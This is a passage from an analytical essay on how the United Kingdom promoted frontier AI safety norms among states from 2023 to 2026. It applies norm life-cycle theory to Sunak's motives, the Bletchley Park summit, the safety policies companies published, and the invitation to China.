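# The United Kingdom as a Promoter of Frontier AI Safety among States, 2023 to 2026

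## How a state promotes a new norm

Between 2023 and 2026 the British government tried to persuade other states that the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause catastrophic harm, and that governments should address the danger together. It hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, founded the first state institute for AI safety and commissioned an international scientific report on the risks. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris summit's statement and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By late 2026 it was campaigning again, for an agreement on human control of AI, which it hopes to reach during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

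Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers build most of the leading models in the United States and China. Britain could not order anyone abroad to agree with it on AI safety, so it had to rely mainly on persuasion. Scholars of international relations have a developed theory of how such persuasion works.

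The campaign's key terms are imprecise. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 summit, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, so a promise about frontier AI covers different models each year. Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on a very large scale, for example through weapons that AI helps someone to build, but lawmakers have no common legal definition of it. California's 2025 law on frontier models attaches duties to "catastrophic risk", and Schwab and colleagues note that this category has no direct counterpart in the European Union's AI Act.

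Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of the scientific report that Britain commissioned, uses a stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition to limit the term to catastrophic cases.

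### The life cycle of a norm

The standard account comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the American political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998). They define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", such as responsible states or responsible companies. A norm can exist without appearing in any law and without everyone obeying it. In the 1990s the United States went on using land mines in South Korea, but American officials felt compelled to explain why. Finnemore and Sikkink take the explanation as evidence that a norm against mines was emerging, since without one the officials would have had nothing to justify.

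In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a successful norm passes through three stages. The first is emergence, when norm entrepreneurs, who may be people or groups, try to persuade others to accept a new standard. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the treaty under which armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain such people without reference to empathy, altruism or belief in the idea itself. Much of an entrepreneur's persuasion depends on what they call things. Campaigners against female genital mutilation won little support while people called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies value male circumcision. They won far more once they changed the name and campaigned against "violence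 against women". Entrepreneurs also have to displace older standards, as Dunant and his colleagues did when they talked commanders out of treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

Next, if enough states adopt the norm, a cascade follows. Early adopters, international organisations and campaign networks press the remaining states with praise and censure. Governments that join at this point often face no demand for the norm at home. They join because they want other states and their own citizens to see them as legitimate, or because they want to belong and be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. For example, few now debate whether women should vote. Habit keeps such a norm in place, and so does professional training, because lawyers, doctors and economists carry their professions' standards into the ministries that employ them.

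A new norm can spread slowly among states and then faster, as women's suffrage did, but many proposed norms never reach the faster stage. Twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

Norm entrepreneurs need an organisational platform from which to promote their norm. Some build one for the purpose, as Dunant did. Others work within an existing organisation, whose other business then shapes the message. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. A purpose-built platform avoids that problem, but its founders have to find the money and the audience themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink add that in most cases a norm must also be built into specific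 international rules or organisations before it can spread widely, because written rules settle what counts as a violation. They allow exceptions such as suffrage, which began its cascade before any such rules existed.

The tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink say norms rarely reach it before about a third of all states have adopted them. The twenty states of 1930 were roughly a third of the states then in existence, and so were the sixty that supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, seven months before governments gathered to sign the Ottawa treaty. The United Nations now has 193 members, so a third would be about 64. The Bletchley Declaration, the non-binding text of the 2023 summit, fell well short of that, with the support of twenty-eight countries and the EU according to the British Foreign Policy Group's commentary *AI Safety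 Summit* (2023). However, Finnemore and Sikkink offer the threshold as a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody had explained why norms tip or said how to predict it. The threshold also counts every adoption equally, even though a signature that requires nothing of a state is poor evidence that it has adopted the norm.

A critical state is one without which a norm's purpose fails, or one with unusual moral standing. For land mines, the critical states were those that made or used them, so it mattered that France and Britain decided to back the treaty in mid-1997. South Africa under Nelson Mandela brought moral authority. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out, but a norm on frontier AI would probably depend more on the main producers joining. Each army that gives up mines leaves fewer in the ground, whatever the others do, whereas an agreement among a hundred countries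 would change little about frontier models if the two countries whose companies build most of them stayed out.

Clear, specific norms also tend to do better than vague ones. According to work that Finnemore and Sikkink cite, campaigns spread best when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and when a short causal chain connects the act to the harm. Catastrophic AI risk would involve bodily harm to innocent people, but the chain from training a model to a mass-casualty event is long, and experts dispute several of its links. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. A state promoting a norm in these conditions has good reason to fund science, since better evidence makes the chain easier to see.

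### States as entrepreneurs

The norm life cycle began as a theory about activists, in which states were mostly the ones being persuaded. Finnemore and Wendt (2024) recall in *When "Old" Constructivism Was New* that it grew out of an argument between Finnemore and Sikkink, who developed it together. Finnemore was interested in the social structures that people take for granted, while Sikkink insisted on the creative and often rule-breaking role of the human rights campaigners she studied.

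Ingebritsen (2002), in *Norm Entrepreneurs*, argued that Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland, which she describes as militarily weak and economically dependent, deliberately promoted norms on the environment, conflict resolution and aid. She called their influence "social power". Her later book, *Scandinavia in World Politics* (2006), traced it to their legitimacy abroad and their political arrangements at home. True and Davies (2017), in *Norm Entrepreneurship in Foreign Policy*, then argued that the agents of powerful states can promote norms too, using a British example. In 2012 William Hague, then foreign secretary, and the actor and UN envoy Angelina Jolie launched the Preventing Sexual Violence in Conflict Initiative, a campaign to end impunity for wartime rape. A state that promotes norms in this way is an entrepreneurial state, a term used here in a different sense from the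 economist Mariana Mazzucato's, which refers to a state that invests in innovation.

A middle-sized state that cannot coerce others relies mostly on its power to convene, its expertise, its reputation and its money. Hague's initiative drew on all four. In *The limits of state-led norm entrepreneurship*, Lawrinson (2023) describes the Foreign Office as the platform, which provided staff and funds, and Britain's seats at the UN and the G8 as venues where Hague could try to win over other governments. Those governments could also object there, however well funded the platform was. The Foreign Office assembled a team of doctors, lawyers, police officers and forensic specialists, which had 73 members by 2013. Reputation seems to need upkeep. According to *A Historical View on the Nordic "Peace Brand"*, the Norwegian government spent more than half a billion kroner in 2016 on peace processes in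 which it acted as a third party. Sweden, once famous as a moral superpower, spent less and was less visible.

These resources give a state limited power over AI companies based elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues use the term "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that influences how people use and regulate AI but hosts no frontier developer. Each such state has to govern models made abroad by companies that it can neither license nor tax. Schwab and colleagues argue that, acting alone, these states cannot write treaties that bind the frontier laboratories, but they can build the operational machinery around such treaties. Britain faces the same limit, although it would be an awkward member of the group because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

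Britain is not the only state promoting norms for AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) presents India as a norm entrepreneur in AI diplomacy whose influence exceeds its material means. According to the paper, India gained that influence by changing how other governments define the problem, which brought the language of development into later negotiations. A state campaigning about catastrophic risk therefore competes with states that want AI diplomacy to focus on other issues.

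### Persuasion, self-interest and four tests

The main objection to this framework is that persuasion and self-interest are hard to tell apart. A government would hold a summit and found an institute whether it sincerely feared catastrophe or wanted prestige and access to the leading companies. Rationalist scholars have long explained norms by incentives, reputation and information, as Finnemore and Wendt acknowledge, without assuming that anyone's values changed. Ministers' statements do not settle the question either. Hague may well have been sincere in calling the prevention of sexual violence both a moral cause and, in Lawrinson's account, central to foreign policy because such violence prolongs conflict and undermines security.

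Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states want, reply that the objection rests on a false choice. Finnemore and Sikkink describe what norm entrepreneurs do as "strategic social construction". The entrepreneurs choose their means rationally, but they aim to change what other people want, including what those people see as their interests. The suffragists worked for the interests of women, yet they first had to persuade most women that the vote was among those interests. The Red Cross had to convince military leaders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. On this view, Britain can be a norm entrepreneur while having an interest in the outcome.

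The reply is right that motives are usually mixed. But if every interest can count as a redefined interest, no conduct could ever show that a state was merely seeking advantage. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that their field had no good theory of persuasion. It is more useful to ask what changed in other states, and what the promoting state did when acting on its convictions was inconvenient. These questions suggest four tests for the British campaign.

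A state's attendance at a summit is weak evidence that the issue has reached its agenda, because ministers travel for many reasons. It is stronger evidence when a government raises catastrophic risk without British prompting, or feels obliged to explain why it is not acting, as American officials did over landmines in Korea.

One test of the United Kingdom's influence is whether other states copied its instruments. Institutes and reports are easy to count, but a government can copy the name and leave out the substance. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 per cent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI are in binding law, and governments gave almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on what they find.

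Whether Britain accepted the restraints it asked of other states is better evidence of its commitment than of its influence. A state gives up little by asking others for restraint if it accepts none itself. But a norm can spread even if its promoters' own country is slow to adopt it. Several of the first suffrage campaigners were British or American, yet both countries adopted women's suffrage ten to twenty years after the pioneers, New Zealand, Australia and Finland.

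Hague's sexual violence initiative is a discouraging precedent for whether Britain would keep promoting a norm once doing so became a burden. Lawrinson judges that by 2014 the norm had reached its tipping point and begun to cascade, but that it still depended on Britain because no other state had taken up the lead. Responsibility then passed from the foreign secretary to a more junior post, and the budget fell from £15 million in 2014–15 to under £2 million in 2018–19. Brazil's government similarly dropped a proposal on the conduct of humanitarian intervention after the foreign minister behind it left office. British ministers were still calling the sexual violence initiative a top priority in 2020, so budgets, staffing and the rank of the minister in charge are a better guide to persistence than a government's stated priorities.

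## Why Britain took up the cause in 2023

In March 2023 the British government set out its plans for regulating AI in a paper whose foreword and summary did not mention catastrophic risk. Ten weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. British ministers had wanted to lead other countries on AI for years, so the main change that spring was their new focus on safety.

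### From AI superpower to AI safety

The idea of a British summit went back to 2018, when a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain hold one on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. The committee's members discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but judged the real risks "far more mundane" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). In 2019 Boris Johnson, as prime minister, asked at the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators". No policy on extreme risks followed at the time.

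Two years later Johnson's government published the *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Most of its actions concern skills, data, computing power, finance and regulation that favours innovation. The last of its long-term actions on governance was to work with national security, defence and leading researchers to understand how the public sector could "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". Ministers also wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk from a general AI whose aims did not match people's. The government had therefore recognised the concern two years before the summit, though it gave it low priority.

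Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper published on 29 March, still treated AI chiefly as a source of growth. It proposed five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, for existing regulators to apply within their own sectors, with no new regulator and, initially, no new law. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, mentioned physical harm, national security, mental health and fears about jobs, and the summary added privacy, human rights and discrimination. As Ritchie and colleagues note, ministers thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because they feared stifling innovation.

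Critics quickly attacked this approach. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords committee, predicted "toothless exhortation" by regulators and no control over the development of AI. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, a scholarly assessment, credited Britain's sector regulators with several useful initiatives but warned that the central government's growing wish to promote innovation by weakening checks would undermine them, especially for general-purpose systems.

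The government announced an initial £100 million on 24 April for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the unit that had run Britain's Covid vaccine programme. The Taskforce's first purpose was largely industrial. Ministers wanted "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models and wide adoption of the technology, although they also spoke of Britain as a "standard bearer" for AI safety.

A month later, on 24 May, Sunak received Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and that Sunak thought Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion of safeguards. It also defends the white paper, then eight weeks old, as deliberately agile.

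Sunak announced the summit in early June, on a visit to Washington. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He also said the three companies had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models. That month he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the Taskforce and shifted its focus to safety. The government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

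Britain used its turn as president of the UN Security Council to call the Council's first meeting on AI, which the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired on 18 July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of those who briefed the members.

Sunak gave his fullest explanation on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society in London. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, he began with AI's opportunities. He then said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and could assist cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also raised the possibility that a superintelligence could cause human extinction, but said there was no need for alarm yet. He announced the AI Safety Institute and proposed an international panel of experts inspired by the UN's climate panel. He did not promise legislation, saying that Britain's answer was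 "not to rush to regulate" because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

### Who persuaded whom

Britain was itself a target of persuasion before it began promoting AI safety norms to other states. Some of the best-known early warnings about advanced AI had come from British universities, including those of the physicist Stephen Hawking at Cambridge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford in 2014. In the spring of 2023 people who had built the technology added their own warnings. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of deep learning, resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind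 and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In his June speech Sunak cited such warnings as a reason for his policy, saying that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us".

The company heads also had the chance to persuade Sunak in person. Ritchie and colleagues, citing the journalist Vincent Manancourt, write that the three argued in May that Britain could lead an international summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies on two people with knowledge of the meeting, credits Sunak with the initiative. In that account, after some polite talk about economic opportunities, he surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he invited them to a summit that his government was already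 planning.

These accounts do not establish who proposed the summit. TIME's chronology is also doubtful, because the Center for AI Safety published the declaration six days after the meeting. The three men may have signed it before it was published, or TIME's informants may have remembered two conversations as one. The official statement of 24 May does not mention a summit.

The companies had a commercial interest in the advice they gave. A government worried about future models would need their cooperation to test those models, and nothing Sunak announced in 2023 placed a new legal duty on the companies. Critics of frontier regulation feared that it would concentrate power and draw attention towards speculative threats. However, commercial interest cannot explain all of the warnings, since Hinton had just left his employer to give his.

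Two investors brought the argument inside the government. Hogarth had signed the March letter and had written about the companies' competition to build human-level AI, arguing that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies, and chaired a public research funding agency. By early June he was advising on the Taskforce. In August the government put him and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, in charge of preparing the summit, according to ITPro's *UK aims to be an AI leader with November safety summit*.

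Clifford and Sunak made much the same case in public. In *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* (The House, 2023), written just before the summit, Clifford argued that companies should not "mark their own homework" when assessing risks. Sunak used the same image at the Royal Society. To support the government's case for the summit, Clifford also quoted a company head, Amodei, who had warned the United States Senate that people could misuse the next generation of systems on a grand scale.

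Think tanks pressed in the same direction. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, welcomed much of the white paper in its response to the technology ministry, but noted that concern about risks to society as a whole had grown since March (CLTR, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, 2023). Axiotes and Bolland (2023), writing for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, urged Britain to lead the creation of an international agency for AI and to make outside audits compulsory for the largest training runs. They also called for lower corporation tax and easier visas. Their paper came out after Sunak had announced the summit, so it cannot have prompted his decision, but it suggests that supporters of light regulation could back a campaign on catastrophic risk.

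Ritchie and colleagues work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the institutions active in these debates. Anderljung was also the first author of a widely discussed 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation. Their history is detailed, but it partly describes their own field's influence. Sunak accepted that field's case for testing and diplomacy but set aside its calls for legal duties on developers.

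### A role after Brexit

By leaving the European Union, Britain lost its vote on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It also had no seat on the Trade and Technology Council, where American and EU officials had discussed AI since 2021. If Britain campaigned for AI safety to find a new role, one would expect its ministers to have claimed leadership on AI before they showed much concern about catastrophe, and to have linked that claim to Brexit.

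In 2021 the technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, wrote that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". Donelan used similar words in the UK Government's white paper, where ministers also said Britain had to act quickly to keep leading the international conversation on AI governance. Sanchez-Graells (2023) described the British approach as an attempt to diverge from the EU's agenda and its AI Act in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*.

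The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, sees anxiety behind this ambition. Ministers described Britain as third in the world for AI, but much of its standing in research depended on one company, DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Excluding DeepMind reduced Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent. Britain had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity and had fallen from third place in 2005 to tenth. In 2018 Hogarth had asked whether the government should have blocked the sale of DeepMind, or should even buy it back. These weaknesses gave Britain a reason to seek influence in AI by other means.

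Brexit does not explain the timing of Britain's turn to AI safety. Britain had been outside the EU for three years by early 2023, and until that spring its ministers had used their freedom to advertise light regulation. They already wanted a role for Britain in March, so something else must explain why they had turned to safety by June.

Brexit helps explain why Britain was quick to adopt the subject once scientists had made it prominent. The EU was well advanced with rules on AI products and on the use of AI in sensitive settings, so any British initiative in those areas would have had to follow the AI Act or compete with it. There was less existing policy on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Clifford wrote in The House that the world had no shared understanding of those risks or of what to do about them, which left an opening for a government that wanted to help develop that understanding.

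### Companies and investment

A government that mainly wanted to attract AI companies would keep its rules light and tell investors that safety was good for business, and the UK Government's white paper and Clifford's article contain both elements. In the white paper, Donelan promised that the new approach would be "a strong incentive" for overseas AI businesses to establish a presence in Britain. Clifford wrote that British leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment from the leading companies. Sunak announced his access agreement to a technology industry audience and assured them that his government "gets it".

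ITPro Today reported that observers saw the summit as an attempt to regain influence and also as a "blatant economic calculation". The United States International Trade Administration had estimated that AI could add $1 trillion to the British economy by 2035. The budget also suggests an economic motive. In the spring of 2023 the chancellor set aside £900 million for AI research computing and a new supercomputer, nine times what the Taskforce received.

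Ministers had a theory that connected talking about human extinction with advertising Britain to AI companies. They argued in the white paper that people and businesses would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, and that managing the risks would build trust. Officials went further in the government's discussion paper for the summit, as the Institute for Government pointed out, calling a loss of trust the "overarching risk" because it would deny the world the benefits of the technology. On this theory, a government could campaign on safety and growth together without contradiction.

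The Taskforce began with the aim of building British capabilities in foundation models, but in the summer of 2023 Sunak turned it into a body for examining models built by others. This change fits the economic explanation less well, because an industrial policy would more naturally have kept the money for industry.

According to TIME, British officials also asked AI companies for the weights of the leading models, the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. With the weights, the government could have examined a system much more deeply than by exchanging text with it. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand the same. Officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

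The wish for investment therefore explains the lack of new law better than it explains Britain's decision to promote AI safety. It gave ministers a strong reason not to legislate, but they could have avoided legislation without holding a summit on catastrophic risk.

### Sunak's legacy and his party

Sunak had to call an election by January 2025. If he was thinking mainly of his own reputation, we would expect him to tie the project closely to himself and hurry to finish it before the vote. He did take personal charge, and the summit opened less than five months after he announced it. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), an official letter from the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, calls him the "driving force" behind the summit. The committee did not regard his paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic as a reward for decisions in office, but it barred him from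 lobbying the British government for the company.

Sunak's background also made the subject attractive to him. He told ACOBA that he had worked with technology companies during fourteen years in finance and learned about the industry while studying at Stanford University, in Silicon Valley. Anand Menon, director of the research group UK in a Changing Europe, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the summit was Sunak's attempt to show the world that Britain was in the lead.

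Party politics explains less of the decision. Sunak's team invited China despite opposition from some Conservatives, including the former leader Iain Duncan Smith, because it thought an agreement without Chinese support would mean far less. If Sunak had wanted only to please his party, he could have held the summit without China. The subject did not embarrass Labour either, because the party could present itself as more willing to act. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called Sunak an "inaction man" who warned of threats to the national way of life and then refused to hurry.

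The survival of Sunak's institute after he lost office in July 2024 is weak evidence on whether it was more than a personal project, because a politician who wanted to leave a legacy would also have tried to build something that lasted. His interest in AI safety probably accounts for much of the speed and prominence of the British effort, but it is not evidence of whether he thought the subject was important or hoped to improve his own image.

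### Belief in the danger

Speeches are weak evidence of sincere concern, so private conduct matters more. A prime minister who believed the warnings would ask about them in private, appoint people who took them seriously, and use money or goodwill to find out whether the warnings were right.

TIME's account of the May meeting is the best of the private evidence. If its informants are right, Sunak himself raised the risks with men whose investment he wanted, and what they had signed worried him. But the informants are anonymous and may have had reasons to present the prime minister well. The dating problem is another reason for caution.

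Sunak chose Hogarth to lead the Taskforce even though Hogarth had publicly called for a pause in the most advanced training and held views that went well beyond the government's own. The choice suggests that the government wanted more than a reassuring figurehead. The funding was also substantial for work of this kind. TIME estimated that the British institute had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart.

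The evidence is weaker on restraint at home. Sunak told the public that AI might in an extreme case end humanity, but he put no new legal duty on the companies. In August 2023 a House of Commons committee asked for a tightly focused AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's yearly programme of legislation. The speech that autumn made only a minor reference to AI, according to *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024).

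Sunak's defence was that the government did not yet understand the technology well enough to write good law. Someone who thought catastrophe possible but very uncertain might reasonably fund tests and a scientific report first. But a government that wanted to look serious without giving up much could have made the same choice. Britain's conduct in 2023 fits both explanations, because the government had not yet had to give up anything important. Ministers' later decisions about whether to legislate and whether to keep AI safety at the centre of their diplomacy are better evidence.

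Even so, belief in the danger explains the timing better than the rival explanations do. Britain had been outside the EU and eager for investment for years, whereas experts' warnings multiplied between March and June 2023, when the policy changed. An opportunistic government might have changed course at the same time, since the warnings also drew public attention to the subject. But Hogarth's appointment and the request for model weights are easier to understand if at least some people in Downing Street were worried. Most likely, Sunak and his advisers thought the danger real enough to investigate, but their other aims limited what they were prepared to do about it.

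### What Britain had to offer

Even a fully convinced British government would have had few means of controlling frontier AI. Ritchie and colleagues compare Britain with three larger powers. The United States has direct influence over the industry because most leading companies are American. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in the week of the summit, required developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests. Companies do not want to lose access to the EU market, so they may adopt EU rules well beyond its borders. China has its own developers and a very large economy.

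Britain has none of these advantages on a comparable scale. The British government has minimal jurisdiction over the most powerful AI companies, according to TIME. It also could not make up the difference with money. Seger put Microsoft's funding of OpenAI in 2023 at $10 billion, while the Taskforce's £100 million was worth about $127 million. Officials learned from the dispute over model weights how little they could demand. They concluded that it was better to stay on friendly terms with the companies than to risk losing all access to the models in a confrontation.

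Britain was well placed to host a summit on AI safety. It had diplomatic relations with both Washington and Beijing, and a history of computing research that it could showcase at Bletchley Park. It also had an unusual concentration of specialists. Seger describes the country as a hub for AI governance, with research centres in Oxford, Cambridge and London, as well as DeepMind's engineers. Britain could use these strengths at a summit without having to introduce regulation.

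Catastrophic risk was also an easier subject for an international meeting than most others in AI policy. Only a few companies could build frontier models, so a small meeting could include most of them. Governments that disagreed about privacy, censorship or trade could still agree that they did not want AI-designed weapons. At a first meeting, Britain could ask them to recognise the problem without asking them to change their laws.

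This structural argument explains the form of the British campaign better than its origin. Other middle-sized countries also had diplomats and scientists and lacked leverage over the companies. Japan used its presidency of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, to start the Hiroshima process on AI in the same year. Britain's weakness gave it a reason to bring others together, but making catastrophic risk the subject required the warnings of that spring and a prime minister receptive to them.

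Britain could achieve only so much by convening other states. In August, before the summit, the Commons committee warned that the EU and the United States were setting the standards. Unless Britain quickly established its own system of governance, the committee said, other countries' rules might become the default even if Britain could have designed better ones. Britain also could not control what other governments announced at the summit. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said there that the United States would create its own AI safety institute, and said of the countries present that "we will compete as nations". British and American officials denied any tension, and one British official told BNN Bloomberg that the United States had told Britain of its plan months earlier.

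## The Bletchley Park summit, November 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023 about 150 ministers, executives, researchers and campaigners met at Bletchley Park, the country house near London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The main result was the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The British government published it on the first day, before most participants had spoken. Sunak had been lobbying other governments for the wording on catastrophic harm since at least mid-October, as Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023).

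### A narrow subject and a short guest list

The government limited the summit to frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. In its introduction to the summit, it said delegates would concentrate on the risks of misuse, such as someone using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and existing international bodies, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

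The summit had five objectives, all of which governments could support without changing their laws. The first was a shared understanding of AI's risks and the need for action. The others concerned future cooperation, safety measures for companies, joint research and the good that AI could do.

Some critics disliked the word "frontier". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. His complaint fits the definition that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had adopted in July, which covered only models more capable than any that then existed. The British definition also covered models that matched the best existing ones, so it included the leading systems already on sale. It excluded less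 capable systems, regardless of how much harm they did.

The government planned for about 100 participants, to keep the discussion small and focused. The published guest list named 27 foreign governments, seven international organisations, 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 universities, research institutes and campaign groups. Half of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

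Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals objected to its subject and guest list in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, had organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International and the main American union federation also signed. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules" (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). They wanted governments to discuss harms they said were already happening, such as employers dismissing people by algorithm and lenders profiling applicants by postcode.

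The government replied that other forums already dealt with these harms, and that it had held preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK to hear from more people. The guest list partly supports the letter. It included more academic and civil society bodies than industry ones, and two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were invited. But it included no trade unions, although many people first encounter automated decisions at work.

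An invitation also did not guarantee much influence. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society guests were American or British. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes her as saying that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, accused the industry of capturing the whole conversation, but she welcomed what she saw as the organisers' late move to include nearer-term risks. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants on both days wanted governments to tackle existing harms as urgently as those at the frontier. The critics therefore had some effect on what delegates discussed, but little on what governments agreed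 to do next.

### What the delegates had to read

The government published three papers on AI risks in the week before the summit. One drew on intelligence assessments of how generative AI might help attackers up to 2025. The Government Office for Science wrote another, which set out scenarios for 2030, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

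The third was the discussion paper on frontier AI, in which UK government officials covered harms to society, misuse and loss of control. They recorded expert disagreement at almost every step. They reasoned that an AI system could take control from people only if it was disposed to do so and capable enough to overcome countermeasures, and they judged that existing systems fell well short on capability. They wrote that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others thought it could happen and might be permanent. On biological weapons, they noted that nobody had yet tested whether a language model helped an attacker more than a web search would. They concluded that the risks needed more research, a position that even a sceptical minister could accept.

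Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies, and six did so on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government published its own list of suggested practices the same day. One was "responsible capability scaling", under which a developer states in advance which risks it will monitor and how dangerous a model's abilities would have to become before the developer slowed or paused work. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* states that none of the practices was mandatory policy.

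Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, then marked the companies against the government's list. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* scores each company on 42 practices, with two points for a practice it clearly met, one for a practice it might have met and none for a practice it failed to meet. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48. Only Anthropic had already published a policy on capability scaling. No company met the standard for quickly withdrawing a model if people began to seriously misuse it.

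These marks measure what the companies had written down, and a firm could lose points for a short answer or a misread question. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that Anthropic had misunderstood one section. Meta's low score also reflects a real dispute over open release, because a developer that lets anyone download its models cannot easily monitor or withdraw them afterwards. Still, although Donelan had no legal power to demand the documents, her request led six companies to describe their conduct in public, and outsiders could now compare them against a common standard.

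### The invitation to China

The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, announced in September that Britain had invited China. Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI, he said, "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech" (VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). Beijing wanted more than a token place, as the state newspaper China Daily made clear in *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023).

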